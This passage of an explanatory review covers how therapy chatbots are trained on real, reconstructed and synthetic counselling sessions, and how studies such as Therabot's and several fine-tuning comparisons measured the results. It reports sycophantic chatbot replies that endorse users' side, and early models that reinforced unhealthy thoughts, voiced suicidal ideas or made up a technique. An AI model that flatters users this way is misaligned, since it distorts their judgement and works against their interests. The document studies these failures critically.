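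Wang and colleagues had 20 experts compare Patient-Ψ with GPT-4 given only a general description of a client with depression or anxiety. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive scores favour Patient-Ψ, the experts gave it 1.3 for overall realism. Its advantage was larger for conversational style (1.3) than for unhealthy patterns of thought (0.6). Plain GPT-4 was too forthcoming. It could explain a client's problem clearly, which many clients can't do, and one expert said talking to it felt "almost like doing therapy with a therapist". When GPT-4 judged the same conversations, it rated the plain version as more realistic, so a model judge is a poor substitute for clinicians here.

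Liu and colleagues reversed the usual arrangement by training Eeyore, a model with eight billion parameters, to predict the distressed person's words, with the other speaker's words as context. Each training conversation came with a profile of the person's symptoms, circumstances and habits of thought. They then used preference training, first on 1,933 pairs of replies that a model had ranked, and later on 250 choices by mental health professionals about which reply sounded more like a real depressed person.

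Fifteen counsellors and senior psychology students talked with Eeyore and with two simulators built on the much larger GPT-4o, one of them a version of Patient-Ψ. They rated Eeyore higher on all five qualities in the questionnaire. Its lead was largest on avoiding the polished, detailed answers typical of AI and on expressing emotion subtly. With so few raters, some differences were not statistically significant. The researchers also did not test the training stages separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the client turns and how much from the preference training.

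Imitating clients has the same limit as imitating helpers. Liu and colleagues argue in *Beyond Compliance* that fine-tuning on a client's replies captures only the surface of resistance, not the motive behind it. They therefore trained their simulator, ResistClient, to work out a motive from the client's background and the counsellor's last remark before each reply, and rewarded it when the reply matched that motive.

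Sabour and colleagues built a simulated client whose resistance depends on how much it trusts the helper. Trust starts at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 4, and each exchange can raise or lower it. The client will mention a symptom such as trouble getting out of bed when trust is low, but will discuss a painful childhood memory only when trust is high. If the helper asks about the memory too early, the client deflects. The scoring draws on an annotation study of 212 real counselling sessions, in which trust often rose by small amounts and less often fell by larger ones. In the researchers' tests on 40 clinical situations, this client resisted more realistically than earlier simulators.

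A chatbot trained in the ordinary way has no equivalent of that score to tell it what the person is ready to talk about.

### Whether generated sessions unfold like human ones

Because so much training data is synthetic, it matters whether generated clients respond to what the helper does. Gong and colleagues studied this as process fidelity, which is how closely a generated session matches human sessions turn by turn as well as in its ending. They compared ten datasets, seven of which already existed: ESConv, AnnoMI, PsyDial, CACTUS, PsychEval, SimPsyDial and PsyChain, a synthetic set in which several models cooperate on each dialogue.

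The researchers generated the other three sets, 2,050 dialogues in total, using GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one set of 1,200, a single model wrote each conversation in one go. In another of 190, separate models played the client and the counsellor. The remaining 660 came from first runs of both methods, without a set topic or length.

Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, labelled the emotion in each turn, and the researchers converted the labels to a distress score between 0 and 1. They also sorted the helpers' turns into eight strategies, such as asking a question or making a suggestion. On a sample of 705 client turns, distress scores from three models correlated at 0.81 to 0.85, but this doesn't show that people would score the turns similarly.

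Several kinds of synthetic dialogue ended plausibly. Nearly all clients began in a negative state in both ESConv's human chats and the new dialogues that one model wrote in a single pass, and similar shares finished in a positive state (67% and 61%). Clients in CACTUS, SimPsyDial and PsyChain finished in a positive state even more often than those in the human chats. But in the new dialogues between two models, most clients never recovered.

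Dialogues could still reach a good ending in very different ways. A client counted as recovered in any turn with a distress score of 0.33 or less. In ESConv, clients first recovered a little over halfway through on average, and they were recovered for 53% of the turns from then on. About half of the total fall in distress took place in the last fifth of the chat. In 100 dialogues by a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, a similar share of endings were positive (70%), and clients first recovered at about the same point. But they were recovered for only 17% of later turns, and 81% of the fall in distress came in the last fifth, as most of these clients felt better mainly because the conversation was ending.

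To find out whether the client's feelings depended on the helper, the researchers used a quantity called conditional mutual information:

I(X_t; Y_{t+1} | Y_t)

Y_t is the client's distress (low, medium or high) before the helper speaks. X_t is the helper's strategy or, in a separate calculation, the helper's emotion. Y_{t+1} is the client's distress in the next turn. The formula measures how much knowing X_t as well as Y_t improves a prediction of Y_{t+1}, compared with knowing Y_t alone. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

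Suppose that highly distressed clients feel better in their next turn half the time, and that helpers ask a question half the time and make a suggestion the other half. If clients felt better after every question and never after a suggestion, the helper's choice would determine whether they felt better, and the mutual information between the two would be 1 bit. If they felt better equally often after both, it would be 0. If they felt better after 62% of questions and 38% of suggestions, it would be about 0.04 bits.

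Two corrections make the estimates more trustworthy. Random patterns in a limited sample inflate the estimates, so the researchers shuffled the helpers' turns many times and subtracted the average result. They also shuffled only among turns from the same fifth of a conversation. Otherwise, a dataset in which helpers always make suggestions late and clients always feel better late would seem responsive, even if the suggestions made no difference.

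The table shows the corrected results next to the share of conversations that ended positively.

| Dataset | Ends positive | Link to helper's strategy (bits) | Link to helper's emotion (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv (peer support) | 67% | 0.039 | 0.019 |
| AnnoMI (acted) | 28% | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| PsyDial (reconstructed) | 57% | 0.027 | 0.020 |
| CACTUS (synthetic) | 78% | 0.040 | 0.009 |
| PsychEval (synthetic) | 48% | 0.034 | 0.008 |
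| SimPsyDial (synthetic) | 84% | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| PsyChain (synthetic) | 88% | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| New dialogues, one model | 61% | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| New dialogues, two models | 20% | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| First runs, one model | 48% | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| First runs, two models | 7% | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Even in ESConv the link is weak, about the size of the 62% and 38% example. In PsyChain, which has the most positive endings, the link to strategy is a tenth as strong, as if clients felt better after 54% of questions and 46% of suggestions. In every synthetic dataset, the link to the helper's emotion was significantly weaker than in ESConv.

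CACTUS and PsychEval match ESConv on the strategy measure, but this may not mean that their clients respond to the helper. A single model wrote both sides of each conversation from a plan, so it could plan a suggestion and the client's relief together. PsyDial has a similar problem, since GPT-4o could see the counsellor's later replies when it wrote the client's lines. The measure tests prediction, not causation, so it can't distinguish clients who react to the helper from clients whose lines were written to fit the helper's.

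The study's main weakness is that it uses ESConv as the standard. ESConv is the only fully real dataset of the ten, but it contains peer support rather than therapy. AnnoMI has people on both sides and helpers who demonstrate a professional method, yet its link to strategy is also far weaker than ESConv's. This may be due to the acting, the many one-word client turns, or the professional style itself. If the style is the cause, recordings of real therapy might also score low, and the synthetic datasets would look less unusual.

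The emotion results are somewhat firmer, because neither AnnoMI nor PsyDial differed significantly from ESConv. But AnnoMI is so small that a real difference could have been missed, and PsyDial's result may come from how it was made. The categories are also so broad that "What was it like to hear me bring them up?" and "How much do you owe?" both count as questions, though the man in debt would probably react to them very differently.

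Better prompts fixed only part of the problem. Gong and colleagues revised GPT-4o's prompt to address one shortcoming at a time and generated 100 dialogues with each version. When they asked for gradual recovery, clients first recovered 38% of the way through the conversation instead of 26%, closer to the 56% in ESConv. When they told the model to make the client's feelings depend on the helper's last message, the link between the client's emotion and the helper's rose only from 0.001 to 0.002 bits. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better on this measure, so these newer models share the weakness. The experiment tested only prompts, so training a model specifically to respond turn by turn might still work better.

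### Emotion in real and generated CBT sessions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feel the Difference?*, made a comparison that avoids the peer-support problem. They transcribed 76 CBT sessions from YouTube and Vimeo and used the 58 that dealt with anxiety, self-esteem or relationships. From CACTUS, they drew ten separate samples of 58 dialogues each, with the same mix of problems. They used a dictionary of scored words to measure how pleasant and how intense the language was, and how much control it conveyed, in each stretch of ten words.

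Over whole sessions, emotional intensity varied much more in the human conversations than in the synthetic ones. The counsellors accounted for a good part of this difference, because human counsellors varied more than synthetic ones in both intensity and pleasantness. For clients, the difference in variability was small and inconsistent. But in all ten samples, synthetic clients' language returned to its normal level faster than human clients' language did after becoming unusually pleasant or unpleasant. If a client calms down two sentences after an upsetting question, the helper has very little distress to respond to.

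Synthetic clients also resembled one another more than human clients did. Their ups and downs in pleasantness had an average pairwise correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.02 among human clients. Wang and colleagues also stress that synthetic clients barely correlated with human ones (0.01), but this is weak evidence of a flaw, because human clients correlated only slightly more with one another.

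Some of the 58 clients in the human sessions may have been acting. The researchers chose YouTube videos labelled as CBT sessions and checked the channels' credibility, but Hu and colleagues' CBT recordings, also from YouTube, were all role plays or teaching cases. The method is also crude, because a dictionary scores "afraid" the same way in "I'm afraid" and "I'm not afraid". The results may not apply to other synthetic datasets, since the comparison includes only CACTUS.

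### What a model could learn from synthetic sessions

In the CBT comparison, synthetic counsellors sounded more like human counsellors than synthetic clients sounded like human clients. The clients' realism still matters when training a chatbot to imitate only the counsellor, because the counsellor's words are replies to the client. If the clients accept suggestions and calm down quickly, the model gets few examples of what to say when a suggestion fails.

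The mix of strategies could make this worse. According to Gong and colleagues, suggestions make up about 15% of helpers' turns in ESConv, but 47% in PsychEval and PsyChain and 49% in SimPsyDial. A model that learned to make suggestions this often would keep offering them to the man with the drawer of letters, who has already shown that he doesn't want them. It might also learn to sound hopeful at certain points in a conversation, whatever the person has just written.

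These are predictions, because neither study trained a chatbot on the dialogues and then tested it with people in distress. The effect may be smaller than predicted, because a model keeps much of what it learned in pretraining and isn't trained to reproduce a synthetic client's quick recovery. Gong and colleagues also acknowledge that synthetic and reconstructed data have sometimes matched or beaten real data on conventional measures, including how well the trained models perform as counsellors.

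## What happened when models were trained on this material

Therabot, a therapy chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College began building in 2019, provides the sharpest contrast between kinds of training data. The researchers trained it on three different collections in turn. Nicholas Jacobson, the professor who leads the project, describes the results in *An Academic Perspective on Developing & Regulating Generative AI for Mental Health*, slides addressed to the US Food and Drug Administration.

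### Therabot's three training sets

The team first trained a model on posts from peer-support forums. It reinforced users' unhealthy thoughts and talked like a depressed person. According to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI*, the model even expressed suicidal thoughts of its own. A model that imitates these posts would be expected to behave this way. Many people who reply on a depression forum are depressed too, so one despairing post often follows another. The forum also has no fixed helper whose replies a developer could select for training.

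The model trained on the second collection, a large set of psychotherapy transcripts, picked up what Jacobson calls the bad habits of psychotherapists. Its replies were generic or stereotyped, with filler such as "mm-hmm", and The Star reports that it always blamed users' problems on their parents. Accounts differ on whether the transcripts came from real sessions or from training films. If they came from films, the failure is weaker evidence about ordinary therapy, because films include lectures and staged demonstrations.

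For the third attempt, psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinical experts wrote dialogues from scratch using CBT methods, and the research team reviewed every one. Clinical experts then rated the chatbot's replies in simulated conversations and judged more than 85% clinically appropriate, up from less than 15% when the model was trained on transcripts.

A difference that large is hard to dismiss, but Jacobson doesn't report how many replies the experts rated, or whether the underlying model stayed the same while the data changed. The comparison may also favour the written dialogues somewhat, because clinicians wrote them to match their own idea of a good reply and clinicians then did the rating. The improvement also took a lot of work. Jacobson puts the total for Therabot at more than 100,000 hours by a team of over 100 people.

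The comparison also used models far weaker than today's, because Therabot passed 85% months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A current general-purpose model already answers questions, stays on the subject and does not say that it wants to die. Training such a model on transcripts would correct far fewer faults and might damage more of what it already does well.

### Why imitation produces filler

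Therapists say "mm-hmm" to invite the client to go on, and it fits almost anything a client might say. Useful replies rarely repeat, because each one fits only what a particular client has just said. Suppose helpers respond to a certain kind of remark with "mm-hmm" 20% of the time and otherwise give one of 80 other replies, each 1% of the time. A model that learns these frequencies perfectly will assign "mm-hmm" 20 times the probability of any other reply, even though helpers said something else 80% of the time.

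The way a chatbot chooses words can then magnify the habit. Developers often set a "temperature", T, below 1 to make its output more predictable. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. With T at 0.5, and each reply treated as a single unit for simplicity, "mm-hmm" gets a weight of 0.2² = 0.04, and the other 80 replies, at 1% each, together get 80 × 0.01² = 0.008. The chatbot would answer "mm-hmm" 0.04/0.048 of the time, or 83%, after learning from helpers who said it 20% of the time.

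Clichés about parents probably arise in a similar way. They sound like therapy and suit most clients, so they are a reasonable guess for a model that can't identify what is troubling a particular client. A stronger model can use more of the conversation, so it shifts probability from all-purpose replies to specific ones. This is one reason to expect current models trained on the same transcripts to produce less filler.

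Filler is also a bigger problem in text than in speech, because a client keeps talking after hearing "mm-hmm", while a chatbot user gets it as the entire reply. Experts writing a dialogue have no reason to include such replies, and developers who use real sessions can filter them out, as Xu and colleagues did with short exchanges.

### The Therabot trial

A clinical trial published in 2025 tested the version of Therabot built on expert-written dialogues. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, it included 210 people with depression, generalised anxiety or an eating disorder, or at risk of one. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to have unlimited access for four weeks and the other 104 to have none.

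Jacobson gives effect sizes (d) of 0.90 for depression, 0.84 for anxiety and 0.82 for eating disorders, all above the 0.8 threshold that researchers conventionally use for a large effect. The effect size d is the difference between two groups' average results divided by the typical spread among individuals. If symptoms follow a bell curve, a d of 0.90 means the average Therabot user did better than about 82% of the people without it.

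Dartmouth also reports that users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety after eight weeks. These percentages include any improvement that would have happened without the chatbot, so the effect sizes are more informative.

The trial is good evidence that Therabot, as the team ran it, helped people more than no treatment did. It can't show that the expert-written dialogues were the reason, because no group used a Therabot trained on anything else. Users spent an average of six hours with the chatbot, and some of the benefit may have come from writing about their problems regularly or from expecting to get better. Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues (2024) note in *Therapy as an NLP Task* that the trial's researchers also monitored every response and contacted participants to correct mistakes. To isolate the effect of the training data, a trial would need to compare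 two chatbots that differ only in the dialogues used to train them.

### Small models before and after training

Other researchers have compared models before and after fine-tuning, though they used scores instead of testing the models with patients. Das, Selek and colleagues (2022), in *Conversational Bots for Psychotherapy*, fine-tuned two models on 1,130 transcripts of counselling and therapy-training videos from Alexander Street. Each model had 345 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. One was GPT-2, which they had first trained on mental health posts from Reddit. The other was DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 that Microsoft researchers had trained on 147 million Reddit conversations.

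The main automatic score, BLEU-2, measures how many words and word pairs a reply shares with what the person in the transcript said next. Ordinary fine-tuning raised DialoGPT's score from 9.0 to 12.0. The score reached 16.8 when the model was also trained to distinguish the true reply from one taken at random from another conversation. The human reference responses scored only 12.2. Since a small model outscored people, BLEU-2 evidently does not measure skill at therapy.

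A psychiatrist and a psychologist then read 30 short conversations produced by the three best models. They found mostly generic advice and information, some of it unhealthy. Das and colleagues partly blame the Reddit posts the models were trained on earlier. All three models were also trained on the videos, so the clinicians' ratings don't measure how the videos affected the replies.

Newer models start from a higher level. Tahir (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Open-Weight Language Models to Deliver Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, used a very large model to write 20-session courses of CBT for 58 imaginary clients. He then trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on these synthetic sessions and compared them with the makers' own general-assistant versions. Each version treated the same five simulated clients, played by another model, DeepSeek-V2.5, for 20 sessions.

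Gemini 1.5 Pro scored the sessions on a modified Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS) with 11 items worth up to 10 points each. The CBT-trained models scored 11.33 points higher on average. Mistral gained the most, rising from 47.2 to 64.2, while Llama, the best of the assistants, rose from 59.8 to 67.9.

Scores rose most for setting an agenda, applying CBT techniques and guided discovery (helping clients reach conclusions through questions). Mistral went from 3.0 to 5.6 on guided discovery. But all six versions scored between 6.3 and 6.9 on interpersonal effectiveness, so training added little there. Tahir also noticed that the CBT-trained models wrote shorter replies and took turns more naturally, while the general assistants often overwhelmed the client with lists.

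These are real improvements in form, which imitation would be expected to produce. But the trained models still explored problems superficially. They sometimes offered to call or text the client, which they could not do, and one made up a technique called "cognitive maintenance bias". Their quality fell noticeably in conversations approaching 4,000 tokens. The 593 scored sessions involved only five clients, so they are weak evidence of how the models would handle a wider range of people.

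### Better conversation, weaker exam results

Training on counselling dialogues can improve a model's conversation while lowering its score on tests of knowledge. Vu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on each of their seven synthetic datasets and tested the resulting models on 1,612 multiple-choice questions from mock exams for American counsellors. The original Llama scored 0.54 out of 1, while the seven trained versions scored between 0.42 and 0.51. When the models could reason step by step before answering, the original again scored highest, at 0.62.

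On CBT questions, most of the trained versions were better than the original at spotting distorted thinking, such as treating one setback as proof of total failure. But all seven were worse at sorting clients' core beliefs into 19 detailed types. Vu and colleagues call this a deliberate trade-off, in which a model delays raising deep beliefs to avoid overwhelming the client. However, the test was a classification task with no client to overwhelm. A simpler explanation seems to be that the models lost some earlier knowledge during fine-tuning.

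Therapists nevertheless preferred the trained model's replies. Vu and colleagues chose the version with some of the best test scores and showed experts its replies to difficult mental health prompts, alongside replies from the original Llama and two other trained models. Without knowing which model had written which reply, the experts favoured the new model in all three comparisons. The exam and the therapists assessed different abilities, so neither result invalidates the other. However, the experts saw only single replies, not how the model continued a conversation.

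More realistic training data did not clearly produce a better model. Vu and colleagues generated a second version of their sessions without the clinical questionnaires that described each client's symptoms. In six of the seven datasets, two psychotherapists rated the invented therapists as less skilled in the version without questionnaires. But models trained on the two versions did about equally well on the counselling exam. The psychotherapists rated only five conversations per dataset, so their scores are too noisy to support stronger conclusions.

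### Real and synthetic data on the same model

To find out whether real sessions make better training data than synthetic ones, a developer has to train the same model on each. Few researchers have done this, and those who did used reconstructed sessions instead of the original transcripts.

Xu and colleagues made the most extensive comparison. They trained three copies of each of seven open models: one on the exchanges reconstructed from caregivers' coaching sessions, one on the synthetic exchanges from GPT-3.5, and one on both. The copies and the original models answered 200 questions from Reddit and a mental health forum. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro 1.0 scored the answers from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, including active listening and safety.

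The two model judges differed on which training data were better. GPT-4 Turbo scored the copies trained on GPT-3.5's exchanges highest in nearly every comparison, while Gemini Pro usually favoured the copies trained on the coaching sessions. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 Turbo is biased towards language resembling that of GPT-3.5, an older model from the same company.

Four people with backgrounds in computing and medicine also ranked the answers from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). For six of the seven models, they ranked the copy trained on synthetic data above the one trained on coaching sessions. The average ranks across all seven models were 2.5 for synthetic data, 3.1 for coaching sessions, 3.0 for both together and 4.7 for no training on either. A bias toward its own company's style therefore does not fully explain GPT-4 Turbo's preference.

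This doesn't show that invented clients teach more than real ones. The synthetic set was 50% larger and covered 33 topics, while the real clients were all caring for someone seriously ill or dying. Its answers also averaged 364 words, compared with 236, and the instructions asked every model to be "comprehensive". The rewriting had also removed much of what made the coaching sessions real. A postdoctoral researcher and three master's students, not clinicians, ranked the answers.

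The gains also depended heavily on what a model could already do. Llama 2, which had not been trained to answer questions, rose from 2.3 to 7.2 in GPT-4 Turbo's scores for active listening after training on the coaching sessions, probably because it had learned to answer at all. Mistral-Instruct could already answer questions, and its score fell from 7.8 to 7.3 after training on the same data. Vicuna was also a chat assistant already, and the human rankers put the original slightly above both the version trained on synthetic data and the one trained on coaching sessions.

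Vu and colleagues also compared models trained on synthetic data with Llama 3 8B trained on the reconstructed dialogues of Psych8k. The Psych8k model scored 0.47 on the counselling exam, within the range of the synthetic versions. Therapists preferred the best synthetic version overall but often judged the two to be tied. Vu and colleagues think that the real material gives replies a natural style. These close results suggest that the source of the data mattered less than other choices, such as how the developers edited it.

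The table sets out some of these results. It shows how the apparent effect of the same training can change direction with the measure.

| Study | Starting model | Training data | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | DialoGPT | Therapy videos | Word overlap (BLEU-2) | 9.0 | 16.8 |
| Tahir | Llama 3.1 8B | Synthetic CBT | Gemini 1.5 Pro, out of 110 | 59.8 | 67.9 |
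| Vu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Reconstructed (Psych8k) | Counselling exam, out of 1 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Vu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Synthetic, therapists' favourite | Counselling exam, out of 1 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Xu and colleagues | Mistral-Instruct | Reconstructed coaching | GPT-4 Turbo, active listening, out of 10 | 7.77 | 7.33 |
| Xu and colleagues | Mistral-Instruct | Reconstructed coaching | Gemini Pro, active listening, out of 10 | 8.08 | 8.13 |
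| Xu and colleagues | Mistral-Instruct | Reconstructed coaching | Human rank, 1 is best | 3.20 | 2.55 |
| Xu and colleagues | Mistral-Instruct | Synthetic | Human rank, 1 is best | 3.20 | 2.35 |

Other studies compare synthetic datasets only with one another. *Graph2Counsel* (2026) trains Llama 3 8B on three of them and compares the results with an existing model trained on CACTUS. The training format also varies: one model was trained to reply based on only the client's last message, while two others were trained with the whole conversation. A difference in their scores would therefore be hard to attribute to the dialogues themselves.

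*MAGneT* (Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych, 2025) splits the writing of each synthetic session among several models. Five each draft a counsellor's reply using one technique, such as reflecting a feeling or asking a question. Another model selects the techniques that suit the moment, and a final one merges the drafts. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on about 450 of these sessions and did the same with sessions from two simpler methods. One was CACTUS, and the other used Psych8k's instructions to invent new conversations, so this "Psych8k" contains no real sessions.

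GPT-4o scored the trained models on six CTRS items, each worth up to 6 points. The model trained on MAGneT sessions averaged 3.70, compared with 3.28 for the Psych8k method and 3.10 for CACTUS. The paper reports the lead over Psych8k as 6.9%, meaning 6.9% of the six-point scale. Psychologists also preferred the MAGneT model to the Psych8k version.

Mandal and colleagues don't report a score for Llama without training, but their other results allow a rough comparison. The training sessions came mostly from an untrained Llama 3 8B following detailed instructions. They averaged 3.75 for MAGneT, 3.48 for the Psych8k method and 3.47 for CACTUS. Each trained model scored lower than the system it was trained to imitate. The test clients may have differed, but these figures are no evidence that training on synthetic sessions improves on good instructions. Training may still save money, because MAGneT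 needs 3.6 times as much generated text and time as the simpler methods, while a trained model writes each reply directly.

### Specialised chatbots and general-purpose models

Nearly all of these experiments used small models, often to keep costs down. Tahir expected that the largest models of 2024 already contained enough information about CBT to do well with instructions alone. Mandal and colleagues found some support for this view when a single 70-billion-parameter Llama model, given one set of instructions, wrote better sessions than MAGneT's group of smaller models.

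Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, ran one of the few trials to directly test whether a therapy chatbot is better for its users than a general-purpose assistant. The 147 adult participants were not receiving psychiatric treatment. One group used ChatMind, an app that delivers a short, goal-directed form of therapy, three times a week for three weeks. Another talked to ChatGPT equally often, mostly using GPT-4o, and a third used neither.

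Both chatbots reduced depression scores on the study's main questionnaire compared with no chatbot, with effect sizes of 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. The difference between the two was close to zero and not statistically significant. Neither had a significant effect on anxiety or well-being. Among ChatGPT users, 62% completed all nine conversations, while 39% of ChatMind users completed all their sessions.

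The trial was a pilot and could easily have missed a moderate difference between the chatbots. It also provides little evidence about training data, because ChatMind's developers had specialised it through instructions and software design instead of training it on therapy sessions. But ChatGPT, without any special preparation, also outperformed no treatment, so Therabot's advantage over an untreated group is weak evidence that its special training was necessary. The effect sizes in the two trials aren't comparable, since Therabot's users had diagnosed disorders or were at risk of one, and had more room to improve.

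No published study compares Therabot with a general-purpose model. Jacobson told Spichak in 2026 that internal data show Therabot is superior, but that the team won't run a comparison study because general-purpose models can be "profoundly unsafe". That is a serious reason not to assign ill people to those models, but it is less of an obstacle to asking clinicians to rate both chatbots' replies to simulated clients, as the Dartmouth team did when choosing Therabot's training data.

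John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess hospital, argues that companies selling mental health chatbots will have to compare them with public models, which are quickly becoming larger and safer. As of June 2026, Spichak found that clinically developed chatbots were still largely untested against public models. The case for training on transcripts therefore depends on gains over old or small models, and nobody has shown similar gains over the assistants people use.

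### What the scores leave out

Most of these results come from a model judge scoring conversations with a simulated client. This method is cheap and puts no one at risk, but errors in the judge, the simulated client and the scoring scale can all favour the same kind of chatbot.

Model judges tend to give generous scores. When Vu and colleagues had four models assess 35 synthetic sessions, the scores were close to the maximum. Two psychotherapists gave the therapists in the same sessions average scores between 11.3 and 15.3 out of 18, depending on the dataset. The models' scores also agreed with one another much more than with the psychotherapists' scores, so adding more judges of the same kind makes a result look more reliable without making it more accurate.

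An AI judge can also give good therapy a poor score. Mandal and colleagues asked GPT-4o to estimate how clients' emotions changed during a session. For clients with a negative attitude, its estimates of the change in positive emotion were worse with MAGneT than with the Psych8k method. But psychologists who compared sessions with such clients preferred MAGneT in at least 76% of comparisons on every quality they rated. The researchers suspect that CBT prompts these clients to voice more painful feelings, which lowers the counsellor's score. A developer who relied on these scores would favour a chatbot that keeps clients cheerful and avoids whatever is upsetting them.

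Simulated clients make the test easier. Tahir instructed DeepSeek to resist mildly, ask for clarification and state preferences, yet the clients it played were still insightful, eager to follow the therapist and rarely confused by a technique, even one that was new to them. A chatbot can score well with such clients by moving smoothly from one exercise to the next, but the man with the drawer of unopened letters would be a much harder test.

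The scales are also biased towards textbook form. The CTRS gives points for an agenda, feedback and homework, and Tahir's models were trained on synthetic sessions that all contained two of these, an agenda and homework. The scale was designed for human therapists. A therapist's habit of setting an agenda may be a fair sign of wider training, but a model may have copied the habit from transcripts without learning other skills. Tahir acknowledges that his changes to the scale, including a new range of scores, affect its validity in unpredictable ways.

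Some developers use a scale even earlier, to select the training data. *The Thinking Therapist* (2025) generated 100 sessions of acceptance and commitment therapy, which encourages people to make room for painful feelings while acting on their values, and trained on the 50 that scored highest for empathy and faithfulness to the method. This is a sensible way to choose data, but it makes an independent test more important, because the model will have learned whatever scores well on the scale.

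Iftikhar and colleagues took 27 text conversations between trained peer counsellors and clients and recreated them with a language model that had instructions for CBT but no extra training. Three licensed psychologists compared the whole sessions. They judged that the model followed CBT procedures more closely, while the human counsellors were better at empathy and collaboration and drew more reflection from clients.

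In earlier studies of single replies, raters often preferred a model's long, positive answers to those of human experts. Over a full session, however, the psychologists found that long replies let the model dominate and left the client less room to take part. This is a reason for particular caution about Xu and colleagues' results, since they tested single answers and their best-ranked training data had the longest replies. Iftikhar and colleagues' method is also flawed, because the clients' messages came from the original conversations and so responded to the human counsellor rather than the model.

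Human experts are a better standard, but an imprecise one. The two clinicians in Das and colleagues' study had a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.29, where 1 is perfect, and the psychotherapists in Vu and colleagues' study reached 0.45 on a similar measure. Therapists from different traditions want different things from a session, so a small panel's preference partly depends on who is on it. Preference is also a poor guide to safety, because people can like a warm reply that agrees with something false (discussed in "Why training for empathy can make a model agree too much").

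### Coaching by people and by chatbot

Coaching has less evidence of any kind, but a randomised trial has measured what happened to clients. *A randomised controlled comparison of the effectiveness of human and AI chatbot coaching* (de Haan, Terblanche and Nowack, 2026) studied 114 senior leaders at an international education company. One group had weekly one-hour sessions with accredited human coaches, a second was asked to use a coaching chatbot for an hour a week, and a third waited for human coaching until the others had finished.

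Only human coaching was effective, with medium to large effects on outcomes including goal progress and well-being. The chatbot did worse than the researchers had predicted. They had expected it to help people reach their goals, but not to improve their well-being or confidence.

The comparison was somewhat uneven. Leaders with a human coach had appointments with someone who would notice if they didn't come, while those with the chatbot were only asked to use it. Participants also knew which kind of coach they had. The researchers favoured a theory that coaching works through two people influencing each other, and they did not register their plan in advance. But every participant completed the questionnaires, so the result can't be due to disappointed clients missing from the data.

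The trial does not test training on coaching sessions. de Haan and colleagues describe the chatbot as "enhanced with generative AI", which could mean only that it was connected to an existing general-purpose model. The chatbot's poor result is therefore not evidence about whether coaching transcripts work as training data. Almost no coaching data is public, so someone would have to record sessions before a trial could settle the question.

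## Why training for empathy can make a model agree too much

Counsellors try to make clients feel understood, and a model trained on their replies will probably learn to sound understanding. A reply can sound understanding by recognising what a person feels, which is validation, or by agreeing with what the person believes and plans to do. Such agreement is sycophancy when it comes at the expense of the truth or the person's interests, and training a model to be warm can make it more sycophantic.

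### Accepting a feeling but not a plan

In an invented message, a woman writes, "My sister left me out of her birthday dinner. She has always hated me. I'm going to post her private texts so everyone can see what she's like." She expresses a feeling (hurt), a belief (that her sister hates her) and a plan (to post the texts).

A validating reply might be, "Being left out by your own sister must really hurt. I can't tell from one dinner how she feels about you. Could the texts wait until you've spoken to her?" A sycophantic reply could start with the same sentence and continue, "She has clearly never cared about you, and people deserve to know." Both replies are warm, so a score for warmth would hardly distinguish them. A reply such as "One missed invitation is not evidence of hatred" is accurate but unkind.

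*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) therefore gives chatbots two separate scores. The sycophancy score measures whether a model follows the evidence, keeps its praise in proportion and holds its position when the user merely insists. The validation score measures whether it acknowledges what the user shared, without exaggerating it or taking over the user's decisions. Calling the woman "traumatised" would lower a model's validation score, because she said nothing like that. The distinction draws partly on the psychologist Marsha Linehan's work on validation in psychotherapy.

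Agreeing too much can also affect what people are willing to do next. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested tone and endorsement separately in an experiment with 804 people. Participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or did not, written in a warm, informal style or a neutral one. People who read an endorsement rated themselves about 62% higher on being in the right and were about 28% less willing to make amends than those who did not. Tone had no significant effect on either measure.

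In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. When the chatbot endorsed their side, they felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. These effects were smaller than in the previous experiment. So a chatbot can be warm without distorting people's judgement, as long as training it to be warm does not also make it endorse their side more.

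User ratings are unlikely to prevent this. Participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return to the chatbot that gave them. A developer who used such ratings for preference training would reward the model for sycophancy.

### Why a therapist can wait

Suppose the woman is in weekly therapy. In the first session, her therapist might respond to "She has always hated me" with "You've felt unwanted for a long time," because a challenge from someone she has just met could make her stop talking. Five weeks later, the therapist knows her better and asks, "You told me your sister drove all night when you were ill. How does that fit?" The therapist accepted the claim only temporarily, and doing so helped build the trust that the later question needed.

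A model trained on these sessions may learn only to accept the client's belief. Suppose the therapist lets the belief pass ten times and challenges it once. If a developer turns each reply into a separate example, ten of the eleven examples teach the model to accept the belief. The eleventh contains the challenge, but it refers to an overnight drive the client mentioned in another session, so the example doesn't show why the therapist brought it up. Datasets of single exchanges, such as Psych8k, make this problem worse.

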